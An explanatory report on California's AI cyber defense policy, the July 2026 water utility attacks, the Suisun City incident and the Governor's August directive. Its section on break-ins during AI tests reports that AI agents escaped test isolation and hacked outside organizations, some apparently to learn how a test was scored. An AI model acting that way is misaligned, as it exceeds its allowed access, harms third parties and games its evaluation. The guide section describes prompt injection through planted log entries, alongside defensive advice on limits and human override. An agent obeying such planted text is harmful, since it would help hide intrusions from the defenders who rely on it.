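The office tells technology chiefs to require AI agents in security work, not "merely permit" them, because making them optional has not changed old habits. Agents are AI systems that take actions as well as give answers. A security agent may need permission to read private logs, change settings or disconnect machines, and an attacker who gained control of it would have the same powers.

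Attackers may not have to break in to do that. Agents read text from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. For example, an intruder might write a false instruction into a field that ends up in a server's logs, hoping the agent will obey it and ignore the break-in. The agent's permissions would not stop this if its normal job includes ignoring alerts.

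The guide therefore calls for limits before an agent works near live systems. A department should define what the agent may touch, cap the damage it could do, decide when it must refer a matter to a person, and make sure someone can override it. For example, a department could let an agent disconnect a laptop on its own but require human approval to disconnect a server. The department should also protect the agent's instructions and tools as carefully as its permissions.

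Requiring human approval brings back some of the delay that automation was meant to remove. Approving narrow actions in advance is a reasonable compromise, as long as the department keeps the list of pre-approved actions short and adds new ones only after testing them.

### Does California have early access?

The office wrote that California was "one of the parties working inside that window", meaning the period when only selected organizations could use Mythos-class models. The public evidence does not confirm that the state had Mythos Preview, though a reader could easily conclude that from this wording.

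The launch partners Anthropic named for Project Glasswing, its early-access effort, were technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation. California was not among them, but it could be one of the roughly 150 organizations added in June, which Anthropic did not identify, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*.

The state's other statements give little evidence that California had access to Mythos. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from April 28, described the model as limited to select partners and did not claim that California was one. The Governor's announcement in June named Claude Security and Claude Code but neither Mythos nor Glasswing. Because the Governor was promoting a partnership with Anthropic, he would have had good reason to mention access to its most restricted model, although security concerns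 or a confidentiality agreement might have prevented it.

The sentence may only mean that California was using the time before attackers got similar tools. That reading fits the rest of the guide, which doesn't require a restricted model for any of its twelve areas. Until the state or Anthropic says more, the claim of early access remains unconfirmed.

The window was also not fully secure. Cal-CSIC's bulletin cited reports that unauthorized users had reached Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic said it had revoked their access. By October, according to Software Improvement Group (2026), a software analysis company, the successors to Mythos Preview were still limited to vetted organizations, but anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, which ran on the same underlying model with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had also folded Glasswing into a larger verification program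 with three levels of access. A state body that wanted strong AI for defense then had more ways to get it, whatever California's status had been in June.

### What Cal-Secure 2.0 adds

The guide covers what an individual department should do, while Cal-Secure 2.0 mostly covers what the state should build for all departments. Cal-Secure 2.0 replaces the 2021 plan, and the California Department of Technology described the change as turning a "compliance-based checklist" into a flexible, risk-based strategy.

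The roadmap includes a fast track for buying AI defense tools. The California Department of Technology doesn't want approval procedures that predate the threat to delay proven tools. It also expects some established security companies to fail or be bought as AI changes the market, and advises departments not to depend too heavily on any one supplier. These aims can conflict, because a quick purchase leaves less time to check whether a department could later move its data to a competitor.

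A test laboratory could reduce that risk. CDT and Cal-CSIC plan to revive and expand the state's cyber range, a practice network where staff can try tools before using them on live systems. One laboratory could test products for every department and check whether an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a log.

Shared services matter most to small organizations. CDT and Cal-CSIC list four:

- **Managed detection and response:** a central team watches an organization's machines and reacts to intrusions.
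- **Managed deception:** the team sets up and monitors decoys.
- **Managed runtime security:** the team watches programs while they run and looks for unusual behavior.
- **Managed vulnerability and patch management:** the team finds flaws and helps to get them fixed.

The guide adds access to AI-assisted analysts and tells small departments to treat the shared services as their default. That is sound advice, since a department with three technology employees can't staff a monitoring center around the clock. It is less clear how much was ready to use. In June the Office of Information Security described the services as ones the two agencies already provided, but a month later CDT wrote that it and Cal-CSIC "will work to support" them.

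The roadmap calls for better protection of critical infrastructure's operational technology (OT) at every level of government, including transportation, water, energy and public safety systems. It treats recovery from a cyberattack as different from recovery after a fire or flood, because an attack may also compromise the backups and replacement machines. These are the right goals, but the roadmap gives them a single paragraph with no deadlines. None of the guide's twelve areas is specifically about OT. Cal-CSIC's OT laboratory was only partly working in mid-2024, so the state was starting from a weak position.

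CDT also wants AI agents to search the state's own code and the software it buys for flaws, and to repair some of them automatically once the technology is mature. It promises to change statewide patching schedules to match how quickly attackers actually exploit flaws, but gives no number. A separate initiative would list where the state uses encryption and prepare to replace methods that quantum computers could break.

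To track progress, each department fills in a profile of its current and intended state for every capability relevant to its work. It rates itself on a five-level scale: Initial, Managed, Defined, Quantitatively Managed and Optimized. Such scales usually run from improvised work, through documented procedures, to measured and steadily improving work. For example, a department that patches software without a set schedule would be at the first level, while one that tracks its patching times and uses them to improve would be near the top.

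The new ratings should be more informative than the old percentages, which counted a capability as complete even if it worked badly. The office also asks for evidence to support each rating. But departments now choose which capabilities apply to them and set their own targets, so a statewide average will be harder to interpret, and a department could appear more successful by setting low targets.

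### What departments have to do

Neither plan is binding. The California Department of Technology (CDT) wrote that Cal-Secure 2.0 is not "a compliance document", and the June guide is advice on carrying it out. The binding rules are in the state's administrative and information management manuals, which are much less specific about speed than the plans. CDT expects the departments under the Governor to comply fully with the manuals.

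| Subject | Binding rule | The guide's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Fix flaws before attackers can exploit them; no public deadline in days | Hours, days or a week, depending on exposure and severity |
| Containment | None required by the vulnerability standard | Automatic responses approved in advance |
| Alerts | For critical ones, reply within an hour and decide within two more | Sort and respond at machine speed with AI |

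The patching rule comes from the California Department of General Services' *Vulnerability and Threat Management* (2021). Taken literally, it is stricter than the guide, because if a flaw became exploitable after six hours, the department would have to fix it before then. In practice, a rule without a numerical deadline is hard to enforce, because a department can't know in advance when an exploit will appear, and an auditor can usually show a violation only after something has gone wrong.

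The California Department of Technology's *Vulnerability Management Standard* (2025) requires departments to be able to scan their systems from inside and outside the network, keep a register of unrepaired flaws, and report how long each has been open. With those records, CDT could enforce a repair deadline if it set one. It may have set one privately, since it keeps its detailed security settings confidential. According to the guide, more requirements will also come through updates to the manuals.

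A binding deadline for exposed systems alone would cover the greatest danger without forcing the same pace on everything else. The departments that most need a deadline are the least likely to adopt one voluntarily, and the state's auditor has repeatedly found some that fail to meet even the minimum standards. The argument for keeping the deadlines voluntary at first is that departments run very different systems, and a uniform rule could push some into installing patches they have not tested.

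Cities, counties, water districts and private utilities do not have to follow the plans or the manuals, although public bodies that accept free MS-ISAC membership agree to follow the Cal-Secure roadmap.

### Money, staff and interrupted services

Neither plan comes with a budget. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom did not name a sum when it launched Cal-Secure 2.0, and the guide advises technology chiefs to ask their own leaders for extra staff or contractors. Departments received additional funding and positions to carry out the original Cal-Secure in 2023–24, according to Cal OES's *Report to the California Legislature on the Summary of Progress*. That was two years after the plan appeared, so Cal-Secure 2.0 could still receive funding later.

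Some of the work costs little. A department can change a default password, approve containment actions or close an unused login page with its existing staff. Continuous monitoring, replacing old systems and patching at night are expensive, and they are also the plans' biggest changes from current practice.

The shared services face the same shortage. Panych counted about 140 executive branch bodies, 500 cities, 58 counties, 1,000 school districts and 2,500 special districts, or about 4,200 organizations. If one in ten asked for managed patching, there would be 420 customers. Cal-CSIC had 24 filled positions in mid-2024. CDT's staff and outside contractors would share the work, and AI would speed up parts of it, but someone would still have to learn how each customer's network is built.

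Many local bodies have nobody to do that. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in May that local governments often have little or no dedicated cybersecurity staff, and that some in Tennessee relied on part-time or shared employees to manage systems behind emergency services. A shared service may be the only realistic option for such organizations, so they are vulnerable if the state withdraws it. When CDT revised its vulnerability standard in 2025, it removed references to services it no longer offered.

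The state also lost Panych, the official most closely associated with both versions of Cal-Secure, who announced in July that he was leaving after more than seven years in the job (Eidam, *State CISO Panych to ‘Take a Leap’ Back to Industry*). In its guide, the office warns that experienced staff take years to develop and are hard to replace, and asks managers to plan for burnout before the expected wave of patches arrives.

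Patching quickly has its own risks. According to Cal-CSIC's April bulletin, public bodies have long patch cycles partly because the public suffers when their systems go down. A bad patch could delay payments for a day on a benefits website, or delay an ambulance on an emergency dispatch system. Automated testing catches some of these problems, but a test copy rarely matches the live system exactly, especially when that system is 20 years old.

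A patch can itself carry an attack if someone has tampered with the supplier's software. The office therefore suggests waiting 30 days before adopting new open-source components, which is in tension with its advice to patch within hours. It acknowledges that such rules can conflict and asks departments to use judgment. Departments could install security fixes for existing software quickly and wait before adopting new software, though an update sometimes contains both.

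Automatic containment can fail in a similar way. The office accepts that some disruption is better than a breach, which is plainly right for an office laptop. Wrongly disconnecting a pump is much more serious, and an intruder who understood the rules might trigger the response on purpose. Automatic responses therefore make most sense for office computers. On OT networks, it is usually safer to warn a human operator by default and to block automatically only at the boundary between the office network and the equipment.

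The office admits that its twelve areas are "a foundation, not a complete defense". They would not stop a criminal from using an AI-generated voice to impersonate a department director and request a payment. They also would not catch every new flaw in a program's logic, such as a website that shows one person's records to anyone who changes a number in the web address. A scanner that looks for known flaws may miss such a problem because the program runs as written.

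The guide also covers recovery from successful attacks. Departments should keep backups that an intruder on the main network cannot reach or alter, and rehearse restoring a service as if the ordinary backups were also compromised. They should time each rehearsal until the public could use the service again, which can be much later than when the data is restored.

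## Attacks on water systems and accidents in AI testing, July and August 2026

In the last week of July 2026, as California prepared to launch Cal-Secure 2.0, hackers attacked water utilities in at least 12 states. That summer, AI models from three companies broke into outside organizations' computers during tests. On August 7, malicious software hit Suisun City's network. Newsom announced the AI Cyber Defense Program three days later.

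### The attacks on water utilities

The attacks first became known in Minnesota, where hackers struck more than 30 community water systems on July 26 and 27. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. The count later rose to at least 12 states, including Michigan, Georgia, South Dakota and New Jersey, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps or report measurements such as water levels. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a July 30 alert, covers two Rockwell Automation models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. After reaching a controller over the internet, the hackers changed its password, which locked out the utility's staff, and its network address,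 which cut it off from the software that monitored it.

The damage depended mostly on what the controller did. If it only reported the level in a tank, the utility lost that reading, but if it ran a pump, the pump could stop. Minnesota officials counted more than 30 systems as "impacted", a term they used for any system where investigators found signs of malicious activity, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, so the figure is not a count of outages.

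One real outage was in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, where the treatment plant's pump stopped working. The city asked residents to save water while it drew on a backup supply (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, NPR, 2026). The mayor said workers isolated the hacked system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes (*U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The city's water tower held enough to supply residents in the meantime.

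Most other places that gave details had milder problems. The table adds accounts from MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) and Construction Dive.

| Place | Effect of the attack | Response and outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Several water and sewer controllers went offline | City restored them; water supply unaffected | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
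| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Problems with some automated controls | Staff used backup procedures; services kept running | MPR News |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Problems at the water plant | City declared a brief state of emergency | McLaughlin |
| Clayton County, Georgia | Brief disruption of OT systems | Boil-water advisory; service back within hours, after tests showed the water was safe | Cybersecurity Dive |
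| New Jersey, two incidents | Operators temporarily lost remote monitoring or control | Staff ran equipment by hand; no interruption | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Michigan, nine systems | State reported attacks | All working safely | Construction Dive |

The FBI also received reports of flooding and lost water pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a pump failure can endanger health even if nobody tampers with the treatment chemicals. Officials in the four Minnesota cities said the attacks had not affected water safety. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that, according to CISA, none of the July attacks caused significant disruption. That seems fair for the country as a whole, but avoiding disruption depended on stored water and on staff who could operate the equipment by hand. A longer outage, or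 one at a utility with a nearly empty tank, could have been more disruptive.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, saw a pattern of attacks on small utilities with exposed controllers and default passwords. But CISA found that the hackers had targeted utilities of all sizes, including some with mature security programs, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026).

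A likely reason is the way utilities connect distant equipment. The controllers that hackers targeted in July were most often plugged directly into a cellular modem, a cheap way to monitor a water tower or a remote pumping station. The modem's IP address usually belongs to the phone company, so a utility can easily leave it off the list it gives Cal-CSIC to scan.

Contractors may have made the problem worse. The FBI noted that outside companies sometimes set up similar networks for many customers, so an attack that works on one network can work on the others. This could help explain why so many victims were in Minnesota, although the FBI did not say so.

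### The advisory of July 22

Federal agencies had warned about similar attacks days earlier. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and five other agencies, 2026), first published on April 7 and updated on July 22, describes attacks since at least March on water systems, energy companies and local governments. The hackers used rented servers and the manufacturers' programming software to connect to badly configured controllers. The agencies called the attacks opportunistic and said they were not reporting a new flaw in the products.

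Some of those earlier attacks were more dangerous than changing a password. The hackers copied the file that holds a controller's instructions and settings, then altered or deleted parts of it. They also falsified the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone knowing. In one case, the altered file left the equipment running normally but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits.

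Staff soon notice when a pump stops, but they may not notice that an alarm is missing until they need it. At least one organization hit in the late July attacks also found altered instructions at several sites. After such an attack, a utility has to check that a backup is clean before restoring it, or it may reinstall the hackers' changes.

The July 22 advisory came out four days before the attacks began, so it can't show who carried them out. It also lists different Rockwell models than the July 30 alert does, along with controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens. But the agencies warned that any controller exposed to the internet could be a target, and they mainly advised disconnecting such controllers from it.

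The advisory had included that advice since April. A utility that followed it then would have been much harder to attack in July. One that first read the warning on Wednesday, July 22, had two full working days before the attacks began on Sunday. The July update also specifically advised changing default passwords, which is quick if someone knows where the controllers are.

### The evidence for Iran

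Several officials told reporters that US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks, but the agencies had not reached a definitive conclusion. The FBI and EPA named no culprit in their alert, and as of August 12 the government had not officially blamed anyone. Gizmodo wrote that federal and Minnesota officials had "accused" Iran, which is stronger than what officials had said publicly.

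Iran had a motive because it had been at war with the United States since February 28. In the July 22 advisory, the seven agencies said the fighting had probably led Iranian-affiliated hackers to step up their attacks. The targets were also similar to those of an earlier campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In that campaign, which began in November 2023, the group broke into at least 75 controllers, including the one at the Pennsylvania water system. A state intelligence-sharing center linked the Minnesota attacks to Iranian-affiliated hackers, according to a leaked WaterISAC memo that TechRadar described.

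The resemblance to earlier attacks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because anyone who can find an exposed controller and guess a default password could use the same method. Officials considered whether someone had posed as Iranian hackers to raise tensions, but experts told the New York Times that this was unlikely.

A group calling itself APT Iran said in August that it had attacked Minnesota together with CyberAv3ngers, according to Check Point Research, a security firm's research arm. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from a Washington research institute, reports that CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility. These may not be two independent claims, since the July 22 advisory lists "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers. APT Iran also said it had access to power grids and telephone systems, and such groups have reason to exaggerate.

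The evidence makes Iran the most likely culprit for the campaign, but it doesn't establish who attacked each utility. Minnesota officials found similarities in timing and technology but had not determined that every case had the same source. The attacker's identity makes little practical difference to a utility, since disconnecting the controller keeps out both Iranian hackers and imitators.

President Trump rejected the attribution to Iran at a Cabinet meeting on July 31. "I think I blame it on Minnesota because they're grossly incompetent," he said, and he called Governor Tim Walz corrupt. He offered no evidence, and his explanation doesn't account for the attacks in other states. Local operators, not the Governor, run Minnesota's municipal water systems. Nikita Shah, who wrote the CSIS commentary, suggested that Trump may have played down the attacks to protect negotiations with Iran,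 but this is speculation.

Walz replied that Trump knew exactly who was responsible, and argued that federal cuts had left the country exposed. The public evidence does not settle that claim either. CISA had helped publish the right advice in April despite its staff losses. More field advisers might have persuaded some utilities to act on it, but nobody has shown that the cuts deprived any particular victim of help.

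A Cal OES spokesperson told NPR that California "avoided an impact in this instance", but that this should not create a false sense of security. It is unclear whether hackers tried and failed in California or went elsewhere. But CSIS lists Cal Water, a large private water company, and the Los Angeles metro as suspected Iranian targets in June 2026.

### Whether the water attackers used AI

No public evidence shows that the hackers used AI in the July water attacks. Neither the July 22 advisory nor the July 30 alert mentions AI, and Gizmodo reported in August that it was unclear whether the hackers had used it. The attacks did not require AI, because search tools for finding exposed devices have existed for years and lists of default passwords are easy to find online.

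AI could still have saved the hackers time, for example by helping them sort through thousands of exposed devices or learn an unfamiliar manufacturer's software. According to Fixed Intel, OpenAI said in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to plan attacks on industrial systems. That makes AI use in 2026 plausible, but it is not evidence that the hackers used it.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that in August US authorities issued a separate warning about AI-enabled hackers targeting exposed Siemens S7 controllers in several industries, including water. The July 30 alert concerned a different campaign, against Rockwell controllers, and the FBI had seen the late July attacks only on those.

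### Break-ins during AI tests

In another set of break-ins that summer, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained access to the open internet during internal tests and hacked into outside organizations. No criminal or foreign government was directing the models. Gizmodo described these separate incidents as a wake-up call for many people in technology and policy.

The OpenAI case is the best documented. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

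OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Gizmodo did not name the organizations that Anthropic's and Meta's models reached or describe any damage. Its report shows that such accidents happened at more than one company, but it is weak evidence of how often they happen, since the public depends largely on the developers to disclose them.

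These incidents show that AI agents can attack real organizations without anyone intending it. They are more realistic than the British range tests in one respect, because the organizations had not volunteered as targets. However, they provide little evidence about the security of water utilities, and they don't show that criminals could get a commercial model to do the same thing with its safeguards on.

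### The attack on Suisun City

Malicious software infected Suisun City's computers at about 5:45 a.m. on Friday, August 7. It disrupted 911 call routing, police and fire dispatch, and city records, according to Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026). The city shut down its entire network to contain the attack and preserve evidence. The shutdown may have been automatic, since KQED reported that the system was set to turn itself off when it detected an intruder.

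Suisun City's dispatchers took calls through the county's dispatch center, and police and firefighters kept responding. On August 8 the council declared a state of emergency, which gave the city quicker access to outside help and a way to recover some of its costs. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and Cal OES assisted.

The office work took much longer to recover:

| Date | State of city services |
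|---|---|
| August 10 | City Hall closed; police lobby open |
| August 18 | Water payment counter reopened, accepting only cash or checks |
| August 31 | City again postponed water shutoffs for unpaid bills, this time to September 23 |
| September 22 | All City Hall departments open to the public, though the Housing Authority only for half-days |

On September 22, more than six weeks after the attack, dispatchers were still working through the county center. CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident* reports that Mayor Alma Hernandez expected the full network might need several more months. The city's updates describe problems with water payments but none with the water supply.

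Some services stayed online because they didn't depend on Suisun City's network. Residents could still apply for permits, register for recreation programs and request public records. The city noted that an outside system hosted its records portal. If the city had separated more of its internal systems, it might have kept some of them running too.

The cause was still under investigation as of the city's September 22 update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident* (2026) cites a report by the news site SFGATE that the council would consider the attackers' demands. Demands suggest extortion, possibly with ransomware, but the city's updates describe the software only as "malicious". On August 21 the city said it had found no sign that the attack had affected personal data, though it was still checking. There is no public evidence that the attackers used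 AI.

### Which attacks AI-assisted defense might have prevented

The July water attacks are strong evidence that utilities have left important equipment exposed, but weaker evidence that an AI defense program is needed, because ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the attacks. The hackers apparently did not need a hidden flaw in the controllers' code, so an AI model that finds such flaws would have helped little.

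AI could help the state search for exposed controllers, work out which utility owns each one, and decide whom to call first. It could also compare a controller's current instructions with a trusted copy. But someone still has to go to the pumping station and change the connection. New York's grants after the attacks were for this kind of basic work, including installing firewalls and dividing networks. More ambitious tools were still in development. McLaughlin reports that the Pentagon's research agency was funding a project with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents that defend water systems' OT in real time.

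The testing accidents are an argument for safer testing. Keeping a model inside a company's test environment is the developer's job, and California's program could not have done it. AI-assisted monitoring might have helped the outside organizations notice an intrusion sooner and limit the harm.

Suisun City is the case where AI-assisted defense would most plausibly have helped, though much depends on the cause, which investigators had not announced. If the hackers explored the network before they did damage, software that watched for unusual logins around the clock might have caught them before 5:45 a.m. on August 7. It might also have disconnected only the infected machines instead of the whole network. If the malicious software did its damage within minutes of arriving, separated systems and backups that could be restored quickly would have helped the city more.

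## The Governor's directive of August 10, 2026, and its progress to December

Newsom's directive gave state agencies three orders. His office described each in a sentence, and left most of the practical questions open.

| Order | What the Governor's office specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI Cyber Defense Program inside Cal-CSIC | Use AI to detect vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to incidents | Staff, tools, budget, starting date |
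| Expand access to advanced defenses, including AI-enabled ones | For local governments and critical infrastructure partners | Which services, who qualifies, who pays |
| Designate an AI Cybersecurity Officer | One in every state agency | Duties, powers, whether these are new jobs |

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom also promised stronger coordination across state government and better preparation for AI-related incidents, but issued no separate order for either. The new officers could help with coordination by giving Cal-CSIC a known contact in each agency.

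Agencies could begin without a new law. The statute on Cal-CSIC, as reproduced by CounselStack, already makes the center the "central organizing hub of state government's cybersecurity activities" and requires it to share information with local governments, tribes, schools and utilities. The center already offered to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. The directive adds AI as a method and requires the center to reach more organizations.

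How many more organizations the program helps depends on what "expand access" means. State agencies, local bodies and infrastructure partners can already request technical support through an online form, according to Cal OES. The program could simply add AI tools to the services they can request. It would do more good by contacting utilities that never ask, since these include the ones that don't know what equipment they have exposed.

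### Executive order or directive

Hernandez calls Newsom's announcement an executive order, but other accounts do not. Government Technology's *California Announces New Statewide AI Cyber Defense Program* gives the numbers of his 2023 and March 2026 orders on AI but no number for this announcement, which it describes only as a direction to agencies. The Oakdale Leader's *AI cyber defense program now under consideration* calls it an initiative, and the headline wrongly implies that the Governor was still deciding.

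The evidence mostly suggests that the August directive was not a formal executive order. Newsom's staff announced the March order in the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), which used the words "executive order" and linked to the text. They did neither in August. On September 18, Newsom signed the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), on independent oversight of AI developers. Its preamble recounts the 2023 and March 2026 orders but mentions none from August.

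That preamble is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also omits a May order on AI and jobs. The Governor of California's online list shows no orders between a July order on sex trafficking and the one of September 18, but it is also missing an order that Newsom signed on September 30, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

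The numbering is also consistent with an August order. Two numbers fall between the May order, N-6-26, and the September 18 order, N-9-26. The trafficking order presumably has one of them, and the other could belong to the August directive or to something unrelated.

The label makes little legal difference. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* defines such orders as "policy directives to state agencies", which also describes what Newsom announced. Under either name, the departments that answer to the Governor are supposed to comply, while cities, water districts and private utilities don't have to. A formal order wouldn't give a neglected utility grounds to sue either, since N-9-26 ends with a standard disclaimer that it creates no enforceable rights.

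The practical difference is larger, because a formal order comes with a public text. N-9-26 names the agency responsible for each task and sets a deadline, so anyone can check whether the agency met it. For the cyber program, the public has only three bullet points in a news release.

### The December 8 deadline

According to Gizmodo, the directive gives state officials 120 days to bring the Governor a completed plan for carrying out the program. Counting from August 10, the plan is due on Tuesday, December 8, 2026. The Governor's office gave no deadline in its release, and Hernandez, Government Technology and the Oakdale Leader don't mention one either.

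The 120-day deadline is unconfirmed, though it would be normal for Newsom. Gizmodo may have seen a fuller document, or it may have taken the figure from the Governor of California's March order on buying AI, *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which gives the Government Operations Agency 120 days for several tasks. Gizmodo's article also goes beyond the release in describing the AI Cybersecurity Officers as a team supervising the repair of both state and local systems. The release only places them in state agencies, which have no authority over a city's computers.

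Gizmodo doesn't identify the "state officials" who must write the plan. Cal OES is the most likely author because it runs Cal-CSIC. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees CDT, would probably contribute the part about officers in state agencies. Caroline Thomas Jacobs, who heads Cal OES, and Nick Maduros, who heads Government Operations, spoke for the program in the announcement.

By early December the state did not appear to have published a plan or named any of the officers. That isn't strong evidence of delay, because the plan is due to the Governor rather than the public, an agency can designate an officer by internal memo, and the state has kept security details confidential before, including each department's progress on Cal-Secure. But a water district preparing next year's budget can't tell from this whether to expect help.

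The September order had a more visible result. It gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, such as requiring a verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models. On November 18, the state released what are apparently the results in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

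The two orders and AB 979 also put a lot of work on the same offices within a few weeks.

| Date | Event | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | Recommendations on AI safety laws due | Government Operations Agency, consulting Cal OES |
| December 8, 2026 | Plan for the AI Cyber Defense Program due, if Gizmodo is right | "State officials" |
| January 1, 2027 | AB 979 playbook due | Cal-CSIC, consulting CDT's security office and the Government Operations Agency |
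| January 4, 2027 | New governor takes office | |
| January 10, 2027 | State budget proposal due | New governor |

Cal OES had expected to need extra staff for the playbook alone. If the same few people also wrote the program's plan, one of the two documents probably got too little attention.

### What an AI Cybersecurity Officer might do

It is unclear how many officers the directive calls for, because "agency" in California can mean either one of the few cabinet-level bodies that each oversee several departments or any state organization. The first meaning would require perhaps ten officers, and the second about 140, going by former security chief Vitaliy Panych's count of executive branch bodies.

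If each officer were a new employee who cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, ten would cost $2 million a year, which the state could easily fund. But 140 would cost $28 million, about as much as the whole expansion of Cal-CSIC that Cal OES sought in 2023. Without new money, most agencies would have to give the title to an existing employee.

The obvious candidate is the information security officer. State agencies have had these officers for years, and a 2010 order described the duties of agency-level officers and made them subject to approval by the state's chief information officer. Giving the same person a second title could still be useful, because that person knows the agency's systems and AI security overlaps heavily with ordinary security. But finding the time would be difficult, since most departments were already short of security staff.

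Going by the state's June guide, the officer's job could include keeping a list of the AI agents in use, deciding what each may access, approving automatic containment in advance, and taking calls from Cal-CSIC at night. The officer's effectiveness depends largely on whether they can stop a project. If a department wants to give an AI agent control of its administrator accounts, an officer with the power to refuse could prevent a serious mistake, but one who can only advise might object and be overruled.

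The two AI science advisers who joined Cal OES and CDT in July have a different job. The California Council on Science and Technology placed them there to advise on the safety of the most advanced AI models (CCST, 2026).

### The Assembly hearing on the same day

At 11 a.m. on August 10, shortly after the Governor's announcement, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jacqui Irwin, the author of AB 979, chairs one of them, the Select Committee on Cybersecurity. The agenda, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), divides the two-hour hearing by subject.

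The agenda gave Anthropic and OpenAI 50 minutes on what the newest models can do and how that changes the threat. Cal OES and Palo Alto Networks, the firewall maker, had 40 minutes on how prepared the state was. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in California, had 15 minutes on evaluating cyber risk and governing AI. These times include questions from members. The agenda doesn't show what the witnesses told members or whether anyone asked Cal OES how it would pay for the program.

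Three of the five witnesses were companies that sell products to defenders, and one of the three, Anthropic, had made an agreement with the state in June. But there were good reasons to invite them, because the companies that build the models know the most about how they work, and members could ask OpenAI in person about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

But the agenda had no slot for a city, county or water utility, the organizations the program is supposed to reach. They could have told members which kinds of help they would use. Someone from a water district could speak only during the five minutes of public comment shared by all speakers.

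### Money

The Governor's office did not connect the program to any appropriation. The state's 2026–27 budget year began on July 1, almost six weeks before the directive, and the Legislature's session ended on August 31, three weeks after it. It is unclear whether lawmakers set aside money for AI work at Cal-CSIC before the program had a name.

When Newsom ordered a statewide plan against sex trafficking in July, Cal OES's *Governor Newsom signs executive order strengthening statewide sex trafficking prevention and response* listed two $10 million amounts in the 2026–27 budget for related grants. The lack of any such figure for the cyber program in August suggests that it started on existing budgets.

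Cal-CSIC already scans networks and has a tool that searches for exposed systems. For the price of a software subscription, it could use AI to sort the results, draft warnings, and suggest which utility probably owns an exposed controller.

Existing staff, though, could not visit hundreds of pumping stations or watch thousands of local networks at night. They also have no money to replace controllers that will never get a patch. Small utilities most need these jobs done, and AI does little to make them cheaper.

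Local bodies have had some federal money for this. The state offered nearly $11.5 million from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, according to Cal OES's *California Is Taking Action to Strengthen Cybersecurity with Grant Program*, with applications due by March 13, 2026. More than $9.6 million of it was for tribes and local bodies, including cities, counties, and school and special districts. Split equally among the roughly 4,000 local bodies that Panych counted, that $9.6 million would come to about $2,400 each, which might buy a firewall but wouldn't be enough to hire an engineer. The grants' future is also uncertain, so the state can't rely on them to equip utilities for its own program.

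### Which federal services California could replace

The White House's proposed $707 million cut to CISA is national, and much of it is unrelated to services for states. Estimating California's part of the cuts that cities and utilities would notice gives a fairer sense of the scale. The table covers three of these cuts and assigns California 11.5% of each, roughly its share of the US population.

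| Federal service | Proposed national cut | California's share |
|---|---|---|
| Regional operations, including field advisers | $42 million, 71 advisers | $4.8 million, 8 advisers |
| Training for outside partners | $45 million | $5.2 million |
| Penetration tests for infrastructure operators | $19.3 million, up to 240 tests | $2.2 million, 28 tests |
| Total | $106.3 million | $12.2 million |

California could afford $12.2 million a year, which is a little over half of the $23.2 million that the 2023–24 state budget gave Cal OES for Cal-CSIC. The estimate is rough, because CISA doesn't necessarily divide its work by population, and a state that hires its own testers loses some of the savings of a national team. The estimate also leaves out the CyberSentry network sensors. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the state's priorities would be a bigger obstacle than its means.

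The state has already replaced one service by paying for public bodies to join MS-ISAC. That worked because MS-ISAC still existed and sold memberships. Field advisers would take longer to replace because California would have to recruit them. Departures from CISA may make recruiting easier, since some of the people who left know the state's utilities.

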